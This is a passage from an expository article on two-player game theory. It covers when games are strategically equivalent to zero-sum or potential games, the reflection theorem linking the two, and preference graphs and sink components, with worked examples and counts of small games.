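| Scissors | −13 | −5 | −9 |

This is Rock-Paper-Scissors with stakes of 4 and a fixed fee of 9, so both players should choose each strategy a third of the time. On an ordinary desktop computer, the algorithm took an average of 3.6 seconds to convert games with 10,000 strategies per player. It can also recognise strictly competitive games, the games where *D* is constant. It can miss a strategically zero-sum game in which a player has a fixed ranking, but such a game has a pure equilibrium that is easy to find directly.

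Some games are not equivalent to a zero-sum game but are close to one. Researchers measure the distance from zero-sum by the rank of *A* + *B*, the smallest number of terms needed to write every entry of the matrix as a sum of products, each a row number times a column number. Zero-sum games have rank 0. Efficient algorithms can find an equilibrium in games of rank 1, but for rank 3 and above the problem is as hard as for games in general. Shifting the payoffs can change the rank without changing the incentives. Dividing ten dollars, for example, is a game of rank 1, and subtracting the ten dollars reduces it to rank 0. Heyman (2019), in *A Manifold of Polynomial Time Solvable Bimatrix Games*, therefore looks for games that a positive affine transformation can bring down to rank 1. The factor *γ* in this transformation comes from solving one quadratic equation.

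### Looser classes

Weaker requirements give larger classes. Each game in the right-hand column of the table belongs to the class in its row but not to the class in the row above.

| Class | What the game shares with some zero-sum game | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly competitive | Payoffs, up to a positive factor and a constant for each player | Running example with the column player's payoffs tripled |
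| Rescaled zero-sum | Payoff differences between own strategies, up to a positive factor for each player | Transformed running example |
| Strategically zero-sum | Ranking of own mixed strategies against every mixed strategy | Game in which Bottom always gains 1 |
| Best-response zero-sum | Best strategies against every mixed strategy | Coordination with a dominant third strategy |
| Order zero-sum | Ranking of own pure strategies against every pure strategy | Rock-Paper-Scissors with a loss of 2 |

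The first four classes are nested, each containing the one before it. Zero-sum equivalent games form a subset of the rescaled class, but not all of them are strictly competitive, and not all strictly competitive games are zero-sum equivalent.

The order zero-sum class contains all strategically zero-sum games. It overlaps with the best-response class, but neither contains the other. If each player in Coordination gets a third strategy that always pays them 5, that strategy is always the best response, as in a zero-sum game where each player's third strategy takes a dollar from the other. The new game therefore has the best responses of a zero-sum game, but it is not order zero-sum, because its original four cells still form a Coordination game and players in a zero-sum game cannot rank them that way. Rock-Paper-Scissors with a loss of 2 is order zero-sum, because each player ranks the three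 strategies as in the ordinary game. But Viossat shows that it does not have the best responses of any zero-sum game. In games that do, players who keep moving towards their best responses always approach an equilibrium, whereas here they end up circling it.

Some properties of zero-sum games hold in a still wider class. Viossat calls a game pre-tight if, in every correlated equilibrium, each player is indifferent among all of their strategies that are played in at least one correlated equilibrium. All two-player best-response zero-sum games are pre-tight, and so is every version of Rock-Paper-Scissors. In a two-player pre-tight game, the Nash equilibria are interchangeable, each player's Nash equilibrium strategies form a convex set, and every correlated equilibrium gives the same payoffs as some Nash equilibrium.

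Other generalisations of zero-sum games preserve the value instead of the incentives. In 1992, Kats and Thisse called a game unilaterally competitive if a player who switches strategy alone gains exactly when the other player loses. The Prisoner's Dilemma is one example, because when a player switches to defecting, that player gains 1 and the other loses 2. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* proves, for a slightly larger class that includes these games, that every equilibrium gives each player exactly the payoff they can guarantee and that committing first brings no advantage.

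In Aumann's almost strictly competitive games, from 1961, equilibrium payoffs still equal the most each player can guarantee, but the players' interests can be much less opposed. In the traveller's dilemma, for example, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers are equal, both receive that number. Otherwise both receive the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. In the only equilibrium, both name 2 and receive 2, which is also the most either can guarantee. Yet a player who commits to choosing 100, 99 or 97 with equal probability leads the other to name 99, and both then expect 98⅓.

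## How does reversing one player's payoffs turn a zero-sum game into a potential game?

In a zero-sum game, the row player receives *A* and the column player −*A*. Reversing the sign of the column player's payoffs gives both players *A*, so every zero-sum game becomes a common-interest game. Matching Pennies, for example, becomes a version of Coordination. Biggar and Shames call the new game the reflection of the original.

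Most zero-sum equivalent games do not have opposite payoffs in every cell, so their reflections do not give both players the same payoffs. Even so, a game's reflection is a potential game if and only if the game is zero-sum equivalent.

### Equal and opposite four-cell differences

Monderer and Shapley's test for potential games uses the same four-cell differences as the zero-sum test. Take any two rows and two columns, start at the top left, and let the players switch in turn until they are back where they began. The column player moves right, the row player moves down, the column player moves back left and the row player moves back up. If *a* stands for the row player's payoffs and *b* for the column player's, the gains add up to

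(*b*₁₂ − *b*₁₁) + (*a*₂₂ − *a*₁₂) + (*b*₂₁ − *b*₂₂) + (*a*₁₁ − *a*₂₁).

If the players take turns switching between two strategies each, they return to the starting cell after four moves. The sum of the gains to the player moving at each step is the row player's four-cell difference minus the column player's. In a potential game, each gain equals the change in the potential, and the potential ends where it started, so the sum is zero and the two differences are equal.

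Conversely, suppose the two players' differences are equal in every block. Then every four-cell difference of the matrix *B* − *A* is zero. As in the zero-sum test, such a matrix splits into an amount *r*ᵢ that depends only on the row and an amount *c*ⱼ that depends only on the column. So *b*ᵢⱼ − *a*ᵢⱼ = *r*ᵢ + *c*ⱼ, and we can define

*P*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢⱼ + *c*ⱼ = *b*ᵢⱼ − *r*ᵢ.

*P* differs from each player's payoffs only by a shift, so it is a potential. Circuits longer than four steps add no conditions. *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024) lists three equivalent statements: the game has a potential, the gains cancel around every closed path, and the gains cancel around every four-step circuit.

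In the running example, the gains around the circuit are 3 for the column player, 2 for the row player, 2 for the column player and 3 for the row player. They add up to 10, which is 5 − (−5). Reflection turns the column player's gains into losses, so the total becomes −3 + 2 − 2 + 3 = 0.

Hwang and Rey-Bellet state both conditions, and they trace the finite two-player version of the second to an exercise in Josef Hofbauer and Karl Sigmund's 1998 textbook on evolutionary games. The first condition is that the differences are equal, which holds for potential games. The second is that they sum to zero, which holds for zero-sum equivalent games.

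William Sandholm developed a version of the test without blocks for finite potential games, and *Simple Characterizations of Potential Games and Zero-sum Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2016) extended it to zero-sum equivalent games. This version subtracts the row average and the column average from each entry of a player's payoff matrix, then adds the average of the whole matrix. This removes every amount that depends on only one player's choice. The game is a potential game if the two players' resulting matrices are equal, and zero-sum equivalent if they add up to zero. In the running example, the row player's matrix becomes (5/4, −5/4) and (−5/4, 5/4), and the column player's becomes the negative of that. If each player has *n* strategies, this test needs *n*² comparisons, while the number needed to check every possible block grows like *n*⁴.

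### The reflection theorem

A two-player game is zero-sum equivalent if and only if its reflection is a potential game.

Reversing the column player's payoffs changes the sign of each of that player's four-cell differences and leaves the row player's unchanged. The two players' differences therefore add up to zero before the reversal exactly when they are equal after it. By the two tests, the original game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game exactly when the new game is an exact potential game.

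Biggar and Shames instead prove the theorem using shifts, which also identifies the potential. In a zero-sum equivalent game, the row player receives *V* plus an amount that depends only on the column, and the column player receives −*V* plus an amount that depends only on the row, for some matrix *V*. Reversing the column player's payoffs leaves the row player's unchanged and gives the column player *V* minus the row amounts. Each player's payoffs now differ from *V* by a shift, so *V* is a potential. Conversely, a game with potential *V* differs by shifts from the game in which both players receive *V*. Reversing the column player's payoffs gives the players *V* and −*V* plus shifts, so the resulting game is zero-sum equivalent.

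Finding the zero-sum game behind a table and finding the potential of the reflected table are thus the same calculation. Write 0 in one cell and walk through the others, adding the row player's gain for each vertical step and subtracting the column player's gain for each horizontal step. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always gains a player 1. Starting from 1 at mutual cooperation instead of 0, to avoid negative numbers, the walk gives:

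| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 0 |
| Defect | 2 | 1 |

If the column player pays these amounts to the row player, each player again gains exactly 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is the minimax solution because its entry is the largest in its column and the smallest in its row. In a game that is not zero-sum equivalent, two routes to the same cell would give different numbers.

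The theorem also holds if we reverse the row player's payoffs instead. In the running example, both players would then receive −*A*, with rows (−2, 1) and (1, −1). This is also a common-interest game, but its pure equilibria are (Top, Right) and (Bottom, Left), whereas reversing the column player's payoffs gives (Top, Left) and (Bottom, Right).

### Reflection with weights

A game is a weighted potential game exactly when, for some positive number *γ*, the column player's four-cell difference is *γ* times the row player's in every block. Multiplying the row player's payoffs by *γ* then makes the differences equal, so the rescaled game is a potential game. In a rescaled zero-sum game, the factor is −*γ* instead. Reflection, which reverses the sign of one player's payoffs, also reverses the sign of this factor, so a game is rescaled zero-sum if and only if its reflection is a weighted potential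 game.

The transformed running example has differences of 5 and −15. Its reflection is:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, −1 | 3, −10 |
| Bottom | 0, −7 | 5, −1 |

The differences are now 5 and 15, so the weights should be 1 for the row player and 3 for the column player. The original matrix, with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1), should serve as the potential. There are four switches to check:

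| Switch | Change in the player's payoff | Change in the original matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Row player, Bottom to Top, against Left | 3 | 3 |
| Row player, Bottom to Top, against Right | −2 | −2 |
| Column player, Right to Left, against Top | 9 | 3 |
| Column player, Right to Left, against Bottom | −6 | −2 |

Both (Top, Left) and (Bottom, Right) are equilibria, with potentials 2 and 1. The row player receives 3 at (Top, Left) and 5 at (Bottom, Right), while the column player receives −1 at both. The equilibrium with the higher potential is therefore worse for the row player and no better for the column player, because the potential does not include the shifts in the players' payoffs.

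Reflection can also turn a theorem about one class into a theorem about the other. Suppose two players rank all pairs of mixed strategies in the same order. The reflection of their game is strictly competitive, so by the theorem of Adler and colleagues, the column player's reversed payoffs equal a constant minus *λ* times the row player's, where *λ* is positive. The column player's actual payoffs are therefore *λ* times the row player's, minus the constant, so the two players have the same payoffs up to a positive factor and a constant.

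### What happens to the equilibria

Unlike shifts and rescaling, reflection changes what the column player wants. If the row player picks Top with probability *p*₁ and the column player picks Left with probability *q*₁, the row player's expected payoff in the running example is

1/5 + 5(*p*₁ − 2/5)(*q*₁ − 2/5).

In the zero-sum game, the row player wants the product to be large and the column player wants it to be small. If either player moves away from 2/5, the other can exploit it. After reflection, both players want the product to be large, and they can increase it by moving away from 2/5 in the same direction. At (Top, Left) the payoff is 1/5 + 5 × 9/25 = 2, and at (Bottom, Right) it is 1/5 + 5 × 4/25 = 1.

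| Reflected running example | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | −1, −1 |
| Bottom | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

The zero-sum game has one equilibrium, in which both players choose their first strategy with probability 2/5, and its value is 1/5. The reflected game has three equilibria, in which each player gets 2, 1 and 1/5, respectively. The third uses the same mixed strategies as the original equilibrium.

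An equilibrium (*p*, *q*) of any two-player game survives the reversal of the column player's payoffs if and only if every column gives the column player the same payoff against *p*. The row player's payoffs do not change, so *p* is still a best response to *q*. If the column player was indifferent among all columns, the change of sign preserves that indifference, so *q* is still a best response to *p*. Otherwise, the columns that *q* uses gave the highest payoff before the reversal and give the lowest after it, so *q* is no longer a best response. In a completely mixed equilibrium, *q* uses every column, so all columns give the same payoff and the equilibrium survives.

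An equilibrium can remain one after the column player's payoffs are reversed even if that player does not use every column. Consider von Stengel's game with rows (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2). In one equilibrium, the row player mixes evenly and the column player always chooses the first column. Every column then costs the column player 1, so the first column is still a best response after the reversal.

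An equilibrium of the zero-sum game is no longer an equilibrium after the column player's payoffs are reversed if that player strictly preferred the chosen column to at least one other. Consider the zero-sum game in which the row player receives 1 and 2 in the top row and 0 and 3 in the bottom row. Its only equilibrium is (Top, Left), with a value of 1. After the reversal, the column player always prefers Right, the row player responds with Bottom, and the only equilibrium gives both players 3.

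Reflection affects the minimax guarantee differently for the two players. The row player's payoffs don't change, so the same strategy still guarantees the row player the value. The column player's minimax strategy still keeps the row player's payoff at or below the value, but the column player now receives that payoff too, so the strategy caps the column player's own payoff instead of limiting a loss. In the last example, Left limited the column player's loss to 1 before reflection, and afterward it gives the column player a payoff of at most 1.

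An equilibrium strategy may also no longer guarantee its player the equilibrium payoff. In the reflected running example, Top is part of an equilibrium but guarantees only −1. Combining Top from one pure equilibrium with Right from the other gives both players −1, so the equilibria are no longer interchangeable. They also no longer form a convex set.

Reversing one player's payoffs in a finite zero-sum game always produces a game with a pure equilibrium, even if the original had none. The largest entry of the players' shared payoff matrix gives one, whereas solving the original game may require a linear program.

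Reflection is also useful for studying common-interest games. If such a game has a completely mixed equilibrium, the same strategies are a minimax solution of the zero-sum game on the same matrix, and the equilibrium payoff is the value of that matrix. All completely mixed equilibria of a common-interest game therefore give the same payoff. No equilibrium can give less, because the row player can always guarantee the value. In Coordination, for example, the mixed equilibrium gives ½ and the others give 1. The result does not extend to all potential games, since shifts can change which equilibrium has the lowest payoff.

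### Games with two strategies each

When each player has two strategies, the game has only one block, and the signs of its two four-cell differences determine the class.

| Four-cell differences | Class | Example, with the row and column player's differences |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite signs | Rescaled zero-sum | Transformed running example: 5 and −15 |
| Same sign | Weighted potential | Coordination: 2 and 2 |
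| Both zero | Zero-sum equivalent and potential | Prisoner's Dilemma: 0 and 0 |
| Exactly one zero | Neither rescaled zero-sum nor weighted potential | Game in which Bottom always gains 1: 0 and 2 |

Swapping the two rows reverses both signs, as does swapping the two columns, so the classification does not depend on the order of the strategies. If we draw all eight payoffs independently from the same continuous distribution, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so half of such games are rescaled zero-sum games and half are weighted potential games.

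Piliouras, Rowland and colleagues (2021) state the result as a lemma in *Evolutionary Dynamics and Φ-Regret Minimization in Games*, citing Hofbauer and Sigmund's textbook, and call weighted potential games "rescaled coordination games". If neither difference is zero, the column player's difference is *c* times the row player's for some nonzero number *c*. The splitting used in the earlier tests then gives shifts that turn the game into one where the row player receives some matrix *C* and the column player receives *cC*. The game is a rescaled coordination game if *c* is positive and a rescaled zero-sum game if *c* is negative.

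Piliouras and colleagues used the lemma to reduce their study of adaptive players to two kinds of game. They assumed that neither difference is zero and that each pure strategy has only one pure best response.

- If the game has no pure equilibrium, it must be rescaled zero-sum, because players in a weighted potential game cannot go round in circles by switching to best responses.
- If it has two pure equilibria, there is a third, mixed one, and the three are isolated points. The equilibria of a rescaled zero-sum game form a convex set, so this must be a weighted potential game.
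- If it has one pure equilibrium, it can be of either kind. The zero-sum game with rows (1, 2) and (0, 3) and its reflection both have a single pure equilibrium.

Games with exactly one zero fall outside both classes because zero multiplied by any positive factor is still zero. They lie on the boundary between the two classes, since an arbitrarily small change to one payoff can make the zero difference positive or negative. When Bottom always gains 1, each player ranks strategies as in some zero-sum game, as we saw earlier, but also as in the common-interest game with rows (1, 0) and (2, 3), so only the sizes of the gains keep the game out of both classes.

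In a symmetric game, the players have the same strategies and exchanging their roles changes nothing. If a player receives *a* or *b* from the first strategy and *c* or *d* from the second, depending on the opponent's choice, then both players' four-cell differences equal *a* − *b* − *c* + *d*. Every symmetric game with two strategies is therefore a potential game, and its reflection is zero-sum equivalent. Szabó and Fáth sort these games by the signs of *a* − *c* and *d* − *b*, the gains from matching the opponent's first and second strategy. If both are positive, the pure equilibria are the two cells where the players match. If both are negative, the pure equilibria are the two cells where they differ, as in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Both cases also have a mixed equilibrium, in which each player picks the first strategy with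 probability (*d* − *b*)/(*a* − *c* + *d* − *b*). If the signs differ, one strategy dominates the other.

When each player has three strategies, one game can contain blocks of both kinds. Rock-Paper-Scissors with payoffs of 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −2 for a loss is an example. If both players choose between Rock and Paper, their differences are 1 and 1, as in a potential game. If the row player chooses between Rock and Paper and the column player between Rock and Scissors, the differences are −4 and 5, which have opposite signs, as in a rescaled zero-sum game. No single factor relates the two players' differences in both blocks, so neither the game nor its reflection is a rescaled zero-sum game or a weighted potential game.

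### Continuous strategies

When players choose numbers, such as prices or quantities, a derivative replaces the four-cell difference. Let the row player choose *x* and the column player *y*. The cross-derivative ∂²*u*/∂*x*∂*y* of a player's payoff *u* measures how quickly the effect of raising *x* changes as *y* rises. Adding it up over a rectangle of choices gives exactly the four-cell difference at the rectangle's corners. If the strategy sets are intervals and the payoffs *u*₁ and *u*₂ are smooth enough, the tests are:

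- potential game: ∂²*u*₁/∂*x*∂*y* = ∂²*u*₂/∂*x*∂*y* everywhere;
- zero-sum equivalent game: ∂²*u*₁/∂*x*∂*y* + ∂²*u*₂/∂*x*∂*y* = 0 everywhere.

Hwang and Rey-Bellet credit the first test to Monderer and Shapley and prove the second themselves. Both follow from the fact that a smooth function has a cross-derivative of zero exactly when it is a function of *x* plus a function of *y*. Reversing *u*₂ swaps the two conditions, so the reflection theorem holds here too. The running example fits this setting, with *p*₁ and *q*₁ as the players' choices and an expected payoff whose cross-derivative is 5 everywhere.

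Suppose two firms choose quantities *x* and *y* of the same good, and the price is 10 − *x* − *y*. The first firm earns *x*(10 − *x* − *y*) minus its costs, and the second earns *y*(10 − *x* − *y*) minus its costs. Both cross-derivatives are −1, so this is a potential game, with potential

10*x* − *x*² + 10*y* − *y*² − *xy*, minus both firms' costs.

In the contest described earlier, by contrast, the two chances of winning add up to 1, so their cross-derivatives are equal in size and opposite in sign, and the game passes the zero-sum test. Reversing the second player's payoffs gives a potential game, though an odd one to interpret, because the second player now wants the first to win and enjoys spending money.

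Costs don't affect either test, because each firm's or contestant's cost depends only on that player's own choice, so its cross-derivative is zero. Changing a cost function changes the player's incentives, and usually the equilibrium, but cannot move a game out of either class. Hwang and Rey-Bellet recommend dropping such terms before testing a game.

The derivative tests do not apply when payoffs jump. For example, if two shops sell the same good and all customers go to the cheaper one, a tiny price cut can double a shop's sales. Hwang and Rey-Bellet's averaging test still works for such games, with integrals over each player's choices replacing the row and column averages.

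## What remains when only the order of payoffs is known?

The four-cell tests compare the sizes of gains, which are often unknown. The rules of Rock-Paper-Scissors, for example, establish only that each player prefers a win to a tie and a tie to a loss. The usual scores of 1, 0 and −1 are one of many choices that fit this order. Part of the relation between zero-sum and potential games depends only on which of two strategies a player prefers against each choice of the opponent.

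### The preference graph

The preference graph of a game has one point for every pair of strategies. An arrow joins two points if they differ in only one player's strategy, and it points to the pair that gives that player the higher payoff. If the player is indifferent, the arrow points both ways. A 2×2 game has four points and four arrows, and a 3×3 game has nine points and 18 arrows.

In Matching Pennies, the four arrows form the cycle described earlier, (Heads, Heads) → (Heads, Tails) → (Tails, Tails) → (Tails, Heads) → (Heads, Heads). In Coordination, two arrows leave (Left, Right) and two leave (Right, Left), and all four end at (Left, Left) or (Right, Right). No arrow leaves (Left, Left) or (Right, Right), so both are pure equilibria.

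Apart from renaming strategies and players, 2×2 games without ties have only two other graphs. In one, both players have a dominant strategy, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in the other only one player does. Each graph has a single end point.

Biggar and Shames first called these diagrams response graphs. They changed the name in *Preference graphs* because "response" suggests a sequence of moves, whereas the arrows record only what the players prefer. The graph determines a game's pure equilibria and shows which pure strategies dominate others. If each arrow is labelled with the size of the gain, the graph keeps everything that shifts leave unchanged. The plain graph omits these sizes, along with comparisons that no player can act on. For example, it does not record whether beating Scissors with Rock is better for the row player than beating Paper with Scissors, because the row player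 cannot get from one outcome to the other alone.

### Ordinal potential games

An ordinal potential game has a function *P* that assigns a number to each pair of strategies. When one player switches strategy, *P* rises, falls or stays the same as that player's payoff does. Unlike an exact potential, *P* need not change by the same amount as the payoff. In Morris and Ui's modified Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting raises the row player's payoff by 1 or 5, depending on the column player's choice. This is not a weighted potential game, but the number of defectors is an ordinal potential for it.

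When no player is ever indifferent, a game has an ordinal potential exactly when its graph has no cycle. A cycle rules out an ordinal potential because *P* would have to rise along every arrow and still return to its starting value. Milchtaich (2026) gives a short proof of the converse in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, crediting the result to Monderer and Shapley and to Kukushkin. The proof defines *P* at each point as the negative of the number of arrows in the longest path that starts there. This number is finite because, without cycles, no path can visit a point twice. If an arrow leads from *s* to *t*, the longest path from *s* has at least one more arrow than the longest path from *t*, so *P* is higher at *t*. In the modified Prisoner's Dilemma, *P* is the number of defectors minus 2, which gives −2 at mutual cooperation, −1 when only one player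 defects and 0 at mutual defection.

If both players received *P* as their payoff, the arrows would stay the same. An ordinal potential game is therefore a game with the same graph as some common-interest game.

When payoffs tie, a game can lack an ordinal potential even if players who switch only when they gain can never cycle. Suppose that in Matching Pennies the row player receives 1 instead of −1 at (Tails, Heads), so the column player receives −1 there. The row player is now indifferent when the column player shows heads, and the column player is indifferent when the row player shows tails. The last two arrows of the cycle therefore point both ways, and (Tails, Heads) is a pure equilibrium. The game still has no ordinal potential, because *P* would have to rise twice and then return to its starting value over two steps on which it may not change. Voorneveld and Norde (1996), in *A Characterization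 of Ordinal Potential Games*, proved that a finite game has an ordinal potential exactly when it has no cycle in which no mover loses and at least one gains. For games with infinitely many strategies they add a condition on the strategy space, which always holds if the space is countable.

### Reversing one player's arrows

The reflection theorem has a version that uses only the arrows of the preference graph. A two-player game has the same preference graph as some zero-sum game if and only if reversing one player's preferences leaves a graph with no cycles, other than cycles made up entirely of ties. Such games are the order zero-sum games, which Biggar and Shames call preference-zero-sum.

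A game has the same graph as some zero-sum game exactly when reversing the column player's arrows leaves a graph with no cycle. If a game shares its graph with a zero-sum game, reversing the column player's preferences in the zero-sum game produces a common-interest game, whose graph has no cycle. Reversing the column player's arrows in the original game gives the same graph, so it has no cycle either. Conversely, if the reversed graph has no cycle, it has an ordinal potential *V*. The zero-sum game that gives *V* to the row player and −*V* to the column player then has the original graph, because the row player's arrows point toward higher *V* and the column player's original arrows point toward lower *V*.

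This proof also gives a way to build the zero-sum game. Suppose Rock-Paper-Scissors pays 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −2 for a loss. Reversing the column player's preferences makes both players want the row player to win. No arrow then leaves a pair where the row player wins. The longest path from a tie has one step, and the longest path from a loss has two, through a tie to a win. Setting *V* to minus the length of the longest path gives 0 for a win, −1 for a tie and −2 for a loss, which is ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors with the row player's payoffs lowered by 1.

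Coordination fails the test, because its reflection is Matching Pennies, which is a cycle. We can also see directly why no zero-sum game can have its graph. Let the row player's payoffs be as follows, with the column player receiving the negatives:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | *a* | *b* |
| Right | *c* | *d* |

For (Left, Left) and (Right, Right) to be the end points, the row player must prefer to match, so *a* > *c* and *d* > *b*. The column player must also prefer to match, but does better when the row player's payoff is smaller, so *b* > *a* and *c* > *d*. Together these inequalities give *d* > *b* > *a* > *c* > *d*, which is impossible.

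The same contradiction arises if Coordination's graph appears in any 2×2 block of a larger game, so no order zero-sum game contains such a block. Likewise, no ordinal potential game contains a block with the graph of Matching Pennies. For exact payoffs, checking the 2×2 blocks is enough to recognise both classes. For orders it is not. Suppose two people play Rock-Paper-Scissors but each would rather lose than tie. From every tie, both players want to leave. The other six pairs form a cycle:

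(Rock, Paper) → (Scissors, Paper) → (Scissors, Rock) → (Paper, Rock) → (Paper, Scissors) → (Rock, Scissors) → (Rock, Paper).

Shapley introduced this graph in 1964. The game has no ordinal potential, yet none of its nine blocks is Matching Pennies. Three have the graph of Coordination, and in each of the other six a player has a dominant strategy. Reversing one player's preferences gives a game that has no Coordination block but is still not order zero-sum. A test for order zero-sum games must therefore check for longer cycles in the reflected graph.

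### A single sink component

A zero-sum game without a pure equilibrium still has a value and minimax strategies. The graph's counterpart to these is the sink component, a set of strategy pairs in which the players can get from any pair to any other by following arrows, but cannot leave the set. Every finite graph has at least one sink component. A sink component with only one pair is a pure equilibrium. In Matching Pennies the sink component is the whole table, while Coordination has two sink components of one pair each.

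Biggar and Shames proved that an order zero-sum game has exactly one sink component.

1. Take two strategy pairs, (*r*, *c*) and (*r′*, *c′*), that each belong to a sink component. If they share a row or a column, an arrow joins them. No arrow leaves a sink component, so both belong to the same one.
2. If they share neither, consider the other two corners of their block, (*r*, *c′*) and (*r′*, *c*). Suppose neither corner belongs to a sink component. Then no arrow leads to them from the original two pairs, so all four arrows point the other way. That is the graph of Coordination, which an order zero-sum game cannot contain.
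3. At least one corner, say (*r′*, *c*), therefore belongs to a sink component. It shares a column with (*r*, *c*) and a row with (*r′*, *c′*), so by step 1 all three pairs belong to the same sink component.

If no player is ever indifferent, each pure equilibrium is a sink component by itself, so an order zero-sum game has at most one pure equilibrium. With ties it can have more. For example, if every payoff is 0, every strategy pair is an equilibrium, but together the pairs form one sink component. In an ordinal potential game without ties, by contrast, every sink component is a single pure equilibrium, and there may be several.

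The pure equilibrium can be hard to find by best responses alone. In this zero-sum game, the table shows the row player's payoffs:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| Middle | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom | −3 | −2 | 3 |

(Middle, Middle) is the only equilibrium, with value 0. But players who start at a corner and always switch to their best response cycle through the corners forever. They leave this cycle only if someone accepts a smaller gain. At (Top, Left), for example, the column player can switch to Middle, which cuts the payment from 3 to −1, and the row player's best response is then Middle, which reaches the equilibrium. A graph that recorded only best responses would have two sink components, the centre and the cycle of corners. Biggar and Shames use a game with this graph in *Preference graphs* to argue that all improving switches matter, not just the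 best ones.

Multiplying every payoff in the table by −1 reverses all the arrows. The centre then has only outgoing arrows, and the other eight pairs form the sink component. In the new game's only equilibrium, both players choose their first and last strategies with equal probability, so only the four corners occur. *Preference graphs* reports that whenever a zero-sum game has a single equilibrium, all the strategy pairs that can occur in that equilibrium lie in the sink component.

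### What the order leaves open

A graph without ties does not change when the payoffs change slightly, so a zero-sum game without ties stays order zero-sum when its payoffs are measured with small errors. The four-cell test requires exact equalities, so it would almost always reject the measured game if each player has three strategies. A sink component can be found in time proportional to the size of the graph.

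The arrows do not determine the mixed equilibria or the value. For any *x* above −1, the zero-sum game in which the row player receives *x* and −1 in the first row and −1 and 1 in the second has the same graph as Matching Pennies. Matching Pennies itself has *x* = 1, and the running example has *x* = 2. In equilibrium the row player picks the first row with probability 2/(*x* + 3), and the value is (*x* − 1)/(*x* + 3). As *x* varies, the probability ranges over all of (0, 1) and the value over all of (−1, 1).

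The order of payoffs may not determine which strategies the players use in equilibrium. In the zero-sum game with rows (0, 2, 3) and (4, 1, 0), the column player mixes the first two columns in equilibrium and the value is 8/5. If the 4 becomes a 2, no arrow in the graph changes, but the column player now mixes the first and third columns and the value is 6/5. In the second game, a mixture of the first column with probability 0.45 and the third with probability 0.55 dominates the middle column, because the column player loses less with it against either row. The graph shows when one pure strategy dominates another, but not when a mixture does.

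If a game only has the order of a zero-sum game, it can also have extra equilibria. The game below has the same arrows as the one with the equilibrium in the centre:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, −3 | −1, −2 | −3, 3 |
| Middle | −2, −1 | 1, 1 | −2, −2 |
| Bottom | −3, 3 | −2, −2 | 3, −3 |

(Middle, Middle) is still the only pure equilibrium, and it gives both players 1. But if each player chooses between the first and last strategy with equal probability, each expects 0, and a player who switched to Middle would expect −2. These mixed strategies form a second equilibrium with different payoffs, which is impossible in a zero-sum game.

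The sink component can also be too large. In the zero-sum game with rows (3, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 2), the column player always loses less with the second column than with the third, so no equilibrium uses the third. Yet following the arrows can lead from any pair to any other, so the sink component is the whole table. Deleting the dominated column first solves the problem in this case.

It is also hard to predict how adaptive players behave from the order of payoffs alone. In zero-sum and potential games, the sink components correspond to the long-run outcomes of a standard model of learning, but *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) gives examples of games in which they do not. *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) constructs a three-player game in which learning players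 drift away from a set of strategy combinations, even though no profitable switch leads out of it.

### Counting small games

There are infinitely many payoff tables of a given size but only finitely many preference graphs, so one can list the graphs. Biggar and Shames did this for small games without ties or dominated strategies. They counted two graphs as the same if renaming the strategies or swapping the players turns one into the other.

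| Size | Graphs | Order zero-sum | Ordinal potential | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2×3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2×4 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3×3 | 156 | 25 | 30 | 101 |

The 2×3 graphs can be found by hand. Since no column dominates another, the column player ranks the three columns in opposite orders against the two rows. The row player prefers one row or the other against each column, which gives eight patterns. Two of these make a row dominant, and swapping the row names pairs up the remaining six, leaving three graphs.

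Suppose the columns are ordered from the column player's favourite against Top to their favourite against Bottom. The game is order zero-sum if the row player prefers Bottom against the first column and Top against the last, and it is an ordinal potential game if these two preferences are reversed. In the third graph, the row player prefers one row against the middle column and the other row against both outer columns. This graph contains a Matching Pennies block and a Coordination block, so it belongs to neither class. It is the smallest graph without ties that belongs to neither.

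Reflection turns every order zero-sum graph into an ordinal potential graph and back, so the two classes are the same size in 2×3 and 2×4 games, where the players have different numbers of strategies. In 3×3 games, exchanging the players turns some graphs into others on the list, and these are counted as one. More of the ordinal potential graphs look the same after the exchange, so fewer of them merge, leaving 30 ordinal potential graphs and 25 order zero-sum graphs.

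The share of graphs in neither class rises from a third in 2×3 games to almost two thirds in 3×3 games. Randomly chosen payoffs produce some graphs more often than others, so these shares are not probabilities. Still, a 3×3 game with random payoffs has a real chance of being order zero-sum and almost no chance of being a rescaled zero-sum game. None of the 156 graphs belongs to both classes, because a game without ties that is both order zero-sum and ordinal potential always has a dominated strategy.

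## Can a game be both zero-sum and potential?

A two-player game can be both zero-sum and potential only if neither player's choice affects how much the other gains by switching strategies. The Prisoner's Dilemma at the start is an example, because defecting gains a player exactly 1 whatever the other does.

### Payoffs that split in two

In every block, the two players' four-cell differences are equal in a potential game and add up to zero in a zero-sum equivalent game. Both conditions hold only if the differences are zero, so a game belongs to both classes exactly when all four-cell differences of both players are zero. Allowing rescaling adds no games, because the column player's difference would have to be both a positive and a negative multiple of the row player's, which again requires both to be zero.

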